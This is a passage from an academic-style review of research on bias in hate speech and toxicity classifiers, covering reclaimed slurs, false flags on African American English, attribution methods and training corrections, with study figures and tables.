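Whether a HateCheck statement is hateful is clear from its wording, but this is not true of many real posts. Suppose 100 people post the same short greeting containing the n-word, 95 to friends who welcome it and five to strangers as an insult. A classifier that uses only the text has to give all 100 posts the same score, so it must either flag 95 harmless posts or miss five insults. An attribution method could correctly identify the n-word as the main reason for the score, which would explain the false flags but would not help anyone tell the friendly posts from the insults.

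The main argument for considering the speaker and the situation is that a rule about a word alone cannot settle cases that depend on who says it to whom. Davidson and colleagues illustrate this with a dispute over the 2017 dataset. Critics said annotators should never label the "-a" spelling of the n-word offensive, because AAE speakers use it so widely. Davidson's team accepts that classifiers should not penalise African Americans for the word, but asks what should happen when a white user says it to a Black user, and how the two users' relationship should affect the decision.

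Sometimes a word is enough to identify the right label. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to detect reclaimed anti-gay slurs in 4,983 social media posts. The Italian slur "frocio" and its plural were reclaimed in 43 posts and not reclaimed in 105, but respellings that swap two letters, such as "forcio", were reclaimed every time. A classifier could learn this from vocabulary, and the competitors' systems did much better in Italian than in Spanish or English.

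The competition also tested whether information about the speaker helps. For Italian and Spanish, teams could submit one system that used only the post and another that also used the author's profile description. In 15 of the 24 comparisons, the profile made the results worse, and the largest improvement was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence against the argument from the speaker, because the profiles often contained nothing relevant. One team complained that descriptions such as "Music lover" and "Madrid" only added noise. But a website usually has no better information, and asking users to declare their race or sexuality would create its own risks.

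Language models may misjudge slurs even when told about the speaker's identity. When Dorn's team told models that an author belonged to the group a slur refers to, the models still wrongly flagged many harmless posts. *Policy Over Purpose* gave models definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use and told them to assume the author was a group member. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 then agreed more with community members, but Llama 3 and WildChat agreed less. ShieldGemma, a moderation model, was told only that reclaimed language does not break the rules. Its results improved, but partly because it became more lenient towards derogatory uses too.

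The same audit gives a reason to distrust language models' explanations of which features of a text led to their decisions. Without the definitions in the prompt, the models' explanations cited features such as emoji or a playful tone. With them, the explanations repeated the definitions' vocabulary whichever label the model had chosen, so they reflected the prompt more than what drove the decision. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the n-word was *derogatory*.

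People face the same difficulty when they lack context. Annotators' agreement on whether a post used reclaimed language (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.60 in the Italian part of the competition but only 0.16 in the English part, where they had no profiles to read. The languages differ in other ways, so missing profiles may not be the cause. Chance and colleagues argue that disagreement is an essential part of how communities perceive reclaimed language. If so, extra context would not remove all of it.

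A slur can also do harm when the speaker belongs to the group it targets. Harris and colleagues note that Black women, Black disabled people and Black LGBTQ people face harassment from both inside and outside the Black community. They warn that false flags on ordinary AAE can obscure these attacks. A moderator who dismissed every flag on an AAE speaker's post as a dialect error would also miss these attacks.

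## Whether correcting a model's reliance on words makes it fairer

Harris and colleagues changed the words in tweets without changing the classifiers. A developer who knows which words cause false flags can instead train the classifier to rely less on those words. Most experiments of this kind concern identity words, which name a social group, such as "black", "woman" or "Muslim". Hateful posts often name the group they attack, so classifiers learn to treat the name itself as a sign of hate. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) describes this as a continuing problem that leads classifiers to flag neutral and even anti-racist posts.

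### Penalising identity words

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Annotators had labelled 2,027 of them hateful. The researchers listed 25 identity words that a simpler classifier had learned to associate with hate, and collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing them. They assumed that the newspaper publishes no hate speech except in quotations, so they counted every flagged article as a false positive. BERT flagged 22.2% of the articles. One sentence it misclassified as hate speech reported that many Africans most feared ethnic hatred of "black against black".

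To measure how much each identity word mattered, Kennedy and colleagues used a variant of occlusion that averages a word's effect over many versions of the surrounding text. They then added these importance scores to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L′ + α × Σ φ(w)²

*L′* is the ordinary loss, which rises as the model's predictions move away from the annotators' labels. *φ(w)* is the importance of identity word *w*, the sum covers all the identity words in a post, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. Because *φ* is an average over many contexts, the penalty mainly reduces BERT's tendency to treat "muslim" as hateful regardless of context. BERT can still learn that the word signals hate when it appears next to a dehumanising phrase.

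The table compares the penalty with simply deleting the identity words from every text.

| Method | News articles not flagged | Hateful Gab posts found | F1 on Gab posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 77.8% | 66.8% | 67.9 |
| Identity words deleted | 89.8% | 60.1% | 63.4 |
| Weak penalty (α = 0.1) | 83.2% | 69.0% | 69.5 |
| Strong penalty (α = 1) | 90.1% | 69.4% | 66.7 |

The strong penalty reduced false positives from 22.2% to 9.9%. Deleting the words worked almost as well on the news articles but, unlike the penalty, made BERT miss more hate. The fall in F1 is smaller than the usual variation between training runs. This is good evidence that developers can use a word-level finding to reduce false positives.

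This result is weaker evidence about discrimination against writers, because the articles are *about* social groups and nobody compared articles by authors from different groups. It also combines all 25 words, so we cannot tell whether articles about Muslims and articles about Christians had similar error rates after the correction. The "-a" spelling of the n-word fell 269 places in BERT's ranking of important words, but Kennedy and colleagues did not test whether this helped AAE speakers.

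### Training on the words people highlight

A developer can also show a model which words people consider important, instead of discouraging it from using certain words. StyLEx, which Hayati and colleagues introduced in 2022, learns to predict both a text's style and the words that HUMMINGBIRD's annotators would highlight in it. HUMMINGBIRD's 500 texts are too few to train such a model well, so the researchers first trained a version to predict highlights, used it to mark words in much larger collections, and then trained the final model on those marks.

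With human highlights, the F1 score for politeness rose from about 71.5 to 74.2 on office emails, which differ from the requests StyLEx was trained on, but fell from 68.0 to 65.8 on similar requests. On texts from new sources, the scores for six of the other seven styles rose by less than 0.6 points, and the score for joy fell by 0.9. The highlights therefore seem to help mainly with politeness, where the original data contained many misleading topic words.

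The words StyLEx picked out matched people's choices much more closely than those picked out by integrated gradients applied to BERT, with an average correlation of 0.44 compared with 0.039. But the researchers did not measure any disparity between groups of writers, and copying people's highlights could make such a disparity worse. The words StyLEx associated with offensiveness include "bitch", "blind" and "racist". A model that gives these words too much weight might flag a blind person's account of their daily life, or a complaint about racism, as offensive.

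Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) did look at groups in *HateXplain*. They asked annotators to highlight the words behind their labels for hateful, offensive and normal posts, and report that models trained on these highlights showed less unintended bias towards the communities that posts target. This result is more encouraging than StyLEx's, but it again concerns the people a post is about, not its writer.

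Closer agreement with people's highlights does not always bring fairer results. *On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (Brandl, Bugliarello and Chalkidis, 2023) found the two to be unrelated in tests on biographies and court cases, and found that methods designed to reduce bias did not always make models fairer. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert, 2026) returned to the HateXplain posts and treated the quality of explanations as a goal of its own. How well a model's important words match people's highlights can depend on which group a post targets, and this match varied much less between groups for the paper's model than for ordinary BERT and RoBERTa. That could help moderators who rely on highlighted words, but it does not mean the model flags fewer harmless posts.

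### Fair reasons and fair results

Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, explain why a model can achieve procedural fairness without outcome fairness, or the reverse. For example, software that sorts CVs is procedurally fair if it uses only skills and ignores names and pronouns, and fair in its outcomes if it accepts men and women at the same rate. Attribution methods can show some of what a model bases its decisions on, but its results have to be measured separately, for instance by its false positive rate. A toxicity classifier could ignore the word "Black" and still flag Black writers more often because of how they write.

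Balkır and colleagues also doubt that attribution will uncover biases nobody suspects. Most methods explain one text at a time, so an analyst needs some idea of the problem to choose which texts to examine. Some biases also do not depend on individual words. For example, techniques that protect the privacy of training data can reduce a model's accuracy most for groups that appear rarely in the data.

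Even when a single word causes an unfair judgement, people may not recognise the problem. If a classifier flags a friendly post because of a reclaimed slur, an explanation that highlights the slur may convince a moderator who doesn't know how the community uses the word that the flag was justified. Developers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's reliance on a sensitive word.

### Individual unfairness and reliance

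In 2022, Balkır and colleagues found only a handful of studies that used attribution to investigate social bias in language software, and most of those looked at a few examples. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, applying 16 variants of attribution methods to BERT, a similar model, RoBERTa, and three small language models. The models judged whether online comments were toxic. Each comment named a group defined by race (Black or white), gender (female or male) or religion (Christian, Muslim or Jewish).

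The researchers used "individual unfairness" to measure how much a prediction depends on which group a comment names:

individual unfairness = |P(original) − average P(versions naming other groups)|

*P* is the probability of the label that the model chose for the original comment. Suppose a model gives "My Muslim neighbours complained again" a 0.60 probability of being toxic. The probability falls to 0.20 when "Christian" replaces "Muslim", and to 0.40 when "Jewish" does. The average of these two probabilities is 0.30, so the individual unfairness is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.

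Reliance is the attribution score of the identity word, or the score furthest from zero if the comment contains several identity words. If hiding "Muslim" lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.15, the reliance measured by occlusion is 0.45.

High reliance does not always mean unequal treatment. If the model gave all three versions a probability of 0.60, its reliance on "Muslim" would still be 0.45, but its individual unfairness would be zero. The model would wrongly take any mention of religion as a sign of toxicity, but treat the three religions alike. Wang and colleagues therefore had to check whether reliance and unfairness are correlated in practice.

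### Finding biased predictions

Wang and colleagues calculated the correlation between reliance and individual unfairness for each combination of group and predicted label, then averaged the absolute values of the correlations. The table gives the results for race with BERT and with Qwen3-4B, a small language model. An attribution method produces many numbers for each word, and they combined these by taking either the average or the overall size, which ignores their signs.

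| Attribution method | BERT | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| Simple gradients, overall size | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Simple gradients, average | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, overall size | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients, average | 0.45 | 0.04 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that attribution can find biased predictions if the analyst chooses a suitable method. That is a fair summary for BERT. But for Qwen3-4B, reliance accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in individual unfairness, even at the best correlation in the table.

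Occlusion does well partly because it resembles the test used to judge it. Occlusion hides an identity word and the test for individual unfairness replaces it, so both measure how the output changes when the same word is altered. An auditor with a list of identity words could also skip attribution and swap the words directly. Attribution needs such a list too, but apparently a short one is enough. When Wang and colleagues calculated reliance from a few pronouns, such as "he" and "her", the results were almost as good as with 222 words per gender.

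Annotators also looked at explanations of 48 predictions and rated how much each prediction seemed to depend on racial bias, to test whether attribution helps people notice it. With the best version of occlusion, their ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with individual unfairness. They found another method's explanations the easiest to interpret, but with those the correlation was only 0.12. A tool can therefore seem clear to moderators without helping them find unfair decisions. However, the experiment was small and included only correct predictions.

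### Language models as bias detectors

A simpler approach would be to ask a language model whether a prediction was biased. Wang and colleagues tried this on 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions about comments that mentioned race, asking both Qwen3-4B itself and the larger GPT-OSS-120B. In another version, they asked each model to name the five words that had most influenced the prediction, and counted the prediction as biased if any of the five was an identity word. For comparison, they used gradients to rank the predictions by their reliance on identity words and flagged the top half.

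A good detector should flag predictions with high individual unfairness, shown here in percentage points.

| Detector | Predictions flagged | Average unfairness, flagged | Average unfairness, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, direct question | 86 | 0.07 | 2.59 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct question | 399 | 4.42 | 2.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, five words | 2,063 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, five words | 2,153 | 3.33 | 1.65 |
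| Gradients, top half | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |

Qwen3-4B's direct answers were misleading, because the predictions it labelled biased were much fairer than the rest. GPT-OSS-120B did better but still missed most of the unfairness. Almost all of the unfairness was in the half of the predictions that the gradients flagged. Both language models are far less capable than the best models of late 2026, which might do better. Gradients would still have an advantage, because they come from the model's own calculations, while a language model's answer may sound plausible without describing those calculations accurately.

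### Choosing the fairest model

Attribution was much less useful for comparing models. Wang and colleagues made seven versions of BERT and four of Qwen3-4B, most of them with a method for reducing bias. They tried to predict which versions would have the lowest individual unfairness on new comments. The simplest approach, measuring individual unfairness directly on a few hundred other comments, ranked the versions of Qwen3-4B perfectly. No attribution method consistently did as well. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also change the attribution scores, so the scores of two differently trained models are hard to compare.

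Differences in error rates between groups were even harder to predict. Neither attribution nor direct measurement on the smaller set ranked the models better than chance. That set had only 500 comments for race and gender and 200 for religion, which may be too few to estimate such differences reliably. A website choosing between toxicity classifiers would therefore need to test them on a larger sample of harmless comments by different groups of writers, rather than rely on a list of the words each classifier uses.

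### Reducing reliance during training

For the practical question, Wang and colleagues trained models with a loss much like Kennedy's:

L = L_task + α × L_debias

*L_task* is the ordinary loss and *L_debias* is the model's average reliance on identity words. Training minimises the total, *L_task* + *α* × *L_debias*. Suppose one version of a model has an *L_task* of 0.40 and an *L_debias* of 0.45. A second version relies much less on identity words (0.05) but makes slightly worse predictions (0.42). With *α* = 0.1, the totals are 0.445 and 0.425, so training favours the second version. With *α* = 0.01, they are 0.4045 and 0.4205, so it favours the first. The researchers tried values of *α* from 0.01 to 100 for most methods and kept the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness.

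The clearest improvement was in false negatives, or toxic comments that a model misses. Before the correction, BERT's false negative rates differed by about 10 percentage points between comments naming Black people and those naming white people, and by 12 points between comments naming women and men. The correction consistently narrowed such gaps, usually with little loss of accuracy. This matters because a moderation system should not miss more attacks on one group than on another.

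The benefit for false positives is less clear. Wang and colleagues report improvements in every group measure for religion with BERT, but the improvements they emphasise for race and gender do not include the false positive gap. That gap was already small, at 0.5 points for race and close to zero for gender. In a separate test for race, which used integrated gradients to calculate the penalty, the reported false negative gap fell from 8.9 points to 2.1, while the false positive gap rose from 1.0 to 3.3. But some of the figures are identical for measures that should differ, which suggests an error in the table.

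The same study also shows that a model can become fairer by one measure and less fair by others. In one experiment, the researchers added copies of the training comments with the groups swapped. For race, this reduced BERT's average individual unfairness from 3.2 points to 0.5, but increased the false positive gap from 0.5 points to 5.9 and the false negative gap from 10.0 to 18.5. A model may give a comment the same score whichever group it names and still make more mistakes on comments about one group, because those comments also differ in other ways.

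When Wang and colleagues combined such changes to the training data with a penalty for relying on identity words, individual unfairness fell almost to zero in some cases. A model that ignored identity words would score the same. Kennedy's experiment with deleting words suggests that such a model would miss more hate speech. The published results for the combined methods do not include accuracy.

### Why these results do not settle the question for AAE

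Wang and colleagues left out comments containing slurs or insulting names for groups, reasoning that such words can legitimately count as evidence of toxicity. That assumption leads to false flags when the slurs are reclaimed. Their additional experiments cover other language models, shorter word lists and sentiment in tweets about men and women, but not dialect.

The method would also need changes to work for AAE. "Muslim" and "Christian" are easy to swap, but habitual "be" has no equivalent that fits the same place in a standard English sentence. A researcher could calculate individual unfairness from pairs of whole sentences in the two varieties, such as those Hofmann's team used. Training would still be difficult because a penalty on the word "be" would affect nearly every English text, and most uses of the word have nothing to do with AAE.

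Swear words are easier to target. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) first trained a simple model whose only input was the number of swear words in a tweet. They then trained RoBERTa alongside it on the 2018 dataset of tweets, so that RoBERTa gained little by learning what the simple model could already predict.

The correction reduced the share of harmless tweets with swear words that RoBERTa flagged from 64.7% to 43.7%. But it also lowered the overall F1 score from 92.3 to 85.6 and raised the false positive rate for tweets with neutral identity words from 10.2% to 14.0%. Making a classifier rely less on one set of words can evidently create errors elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues did not report how the corrected version classified tweets in AAE.

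The test could provide very little evidence about reclaimed slurs. Judging by the published figures, annotators had labelled only 14 of the 553 test tweets with slurs or similar words as harmless. Ordinary RoBERTa flagged 12 of those 14, and a correction covering slurs and identity words as well as swear words reduced this to 10.

### Correcting for dialect directly

In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) used adversarial training to try to make a classifier ignore dialect without listing words. One part of their system turns a tweet into numbers. From these numbers, a second part predicts whether the tweet is abusive, and a third, the adversary, predicts whether it is in AAE. Training rewards the first part for producing numbers that help to detect abuse but leave the adversary's predictions no better than chance.

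Zhou and colleagues tried two other approaches. One resembled their correction for swear words, except that the simple model was given only a tweet's estimated dialect. For the other, they trained RoBERTa on the third of the tweets that were hardest for a model to learn, since easy tweets often contain obvious but misleading cues.

They also tried correcting the labels. They had GPT-3, an early language model, rewrite AAE tweets in white-aligned English. If annotators had labelled a tweet toxic but a classifier judged the rewritten version harmless, the researchers changed the original label to harmless. They changed the labels of 954 of the 8,260 AAE tweets labelled toxic, or 12%.

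The table gives the false positive rates for AAE tweets in the test data. Xia's figures cover only flags for offensive or abusive language, while Zhou's also cover hate, so the rows from the two studies are not directly comparable.

| Correction | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 2018 dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Adversarial training | 2017 dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
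| Simple model of dialect | 2018 dataset | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| Hardest third of tweets | 2018 dataset | 16.8% | 13.7% |
| Changed labels | 2018 dataset | 16.8% | 12.7% |

Adversarial training helped a little on the 2018 dataset. Its failure on the 2017 dataset is hard to interpret because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE test tweets hateful or offensive, leaving only 49 harmless ones. The apparent increase in false positives amounts to about two tweets. On a larger sample of everyday AAE tweets, the correction raised the false positive rate slightly for the classifier trained on the 2017 data, from 23.7% to 24.3%, and lowered it from 16.4% to 14.3% for the one trained on the 2018 data. Xia and colleagues did not report false positive rates for white-aligned English, so their results do not show whether the gap between dialects narrowed.

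Zhou and colleagues ran their classifiers on 12,000 tweets by people who had stated their race, and assumed that Black and white authors were equally likely to write toxic tweets. Ordinary RoBERTa flagged 12.6% of tweets by African American authors and 7.2% of tweets by white authors. Training on the hardest tweets left the gap almost unchanged, although it had reduced false positives on African American English. With the changed labels, the rates were 10.6% and 6.9%, so the gap narrowed from 5.4 percentage points to 3.7.

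This improvement may rest on few tweets. If the sample reflects the proportions of Black and white participants in the original survey, it contains about 1,100 tweets by African American authors, and changing the labels removed the flags from around 22 of them.

In principle, correcting labels has a clear advantage over methods that weaken the link between dialect and toxicity. If annotators labelled a friendly AAE tweet toxic, those methods still reward a classifier for flagging it, as ordinary training does. Changing the label removes this conflict between the method and its training data.

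Words probably played a large part in the relabelling too. In the three published examples of changed labels, GPT-3 had replaced "yo ass" with "you", the n-word with "guy" and "fuck with" with "like". Harris and colleagues made similar swaps, but Zhou's team used theirs to find labels to correct instead of changing what people had written. Using swaps this way may therefore be one of the more useful ways to apply word-level analysis to AAE.

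The procedure also makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84%. GPT-3 could turn a real insult into a polite sentence, and the system would then mark the insult harmless. They advise against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE, and recommend asking AAE speakers or experts to label the tweets.

Selecting words automatically may be another option. *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization* (Chuang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a system in which one part chooses the words that another part may use to judge a tweet. It aims to exclude words linked with toxicity only because of an identity word or a dialect. The paper reports lower false positive rates than earlier correction methods for both identity words and dialect. This is some of the most direct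 evidence that controlling which words a classifier uses can help AAE speakers, although the system learns which words to exclude without needing an analyst to identify them.

### Advice from style checkers

Style checkers such as Grammarly and Textio instead suggest changes to the writer's text, and do not change the people or software that will read it. The experiments above did not test these products, and so do not show whether they give AAE speakers or women more unnecessary advice than other writers.

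Such advice can still help the person who receives it. Suppose an applicant writes "I be working weekends" to a recruiter who does not know AAE. A warning lets the applicant decide whether to rephrase the sentence, and rephrasing it may prevent a misunderstanding that would lose them an interview. But the applicant has to do extra work because of the recruiter's ignorance, possibly in every message. One of the women Troutman interviewed already avoided "talking with an attitude" at work because outsiders would find it rude, and a style checker could add to that pressure.

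The advice may not even work. When Harris and colleagues replaced swear words in AAE tweets, their classifiers still flagged more than half of the new versions. A checker can also encourage the wrong change. StyLEx classified one impolite request as polite because it contained "please", so a writer guided by it might add the word and leave a hostile message otherwise unchanged.

A company could test its checker by giving it harmless messages from different groups of writers and counting how many suggestions each group receives. It could then ask recipients to rate the original and revised messages without knowing which is which. If the revisions made no difference to the ratings but one group received many more suggestions, the checker would create work for that group without benefit.

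The wording of the advice also matters. It is accurate to warn that some readers may take habitual "be" for a mistake, but false to call it incorrect.
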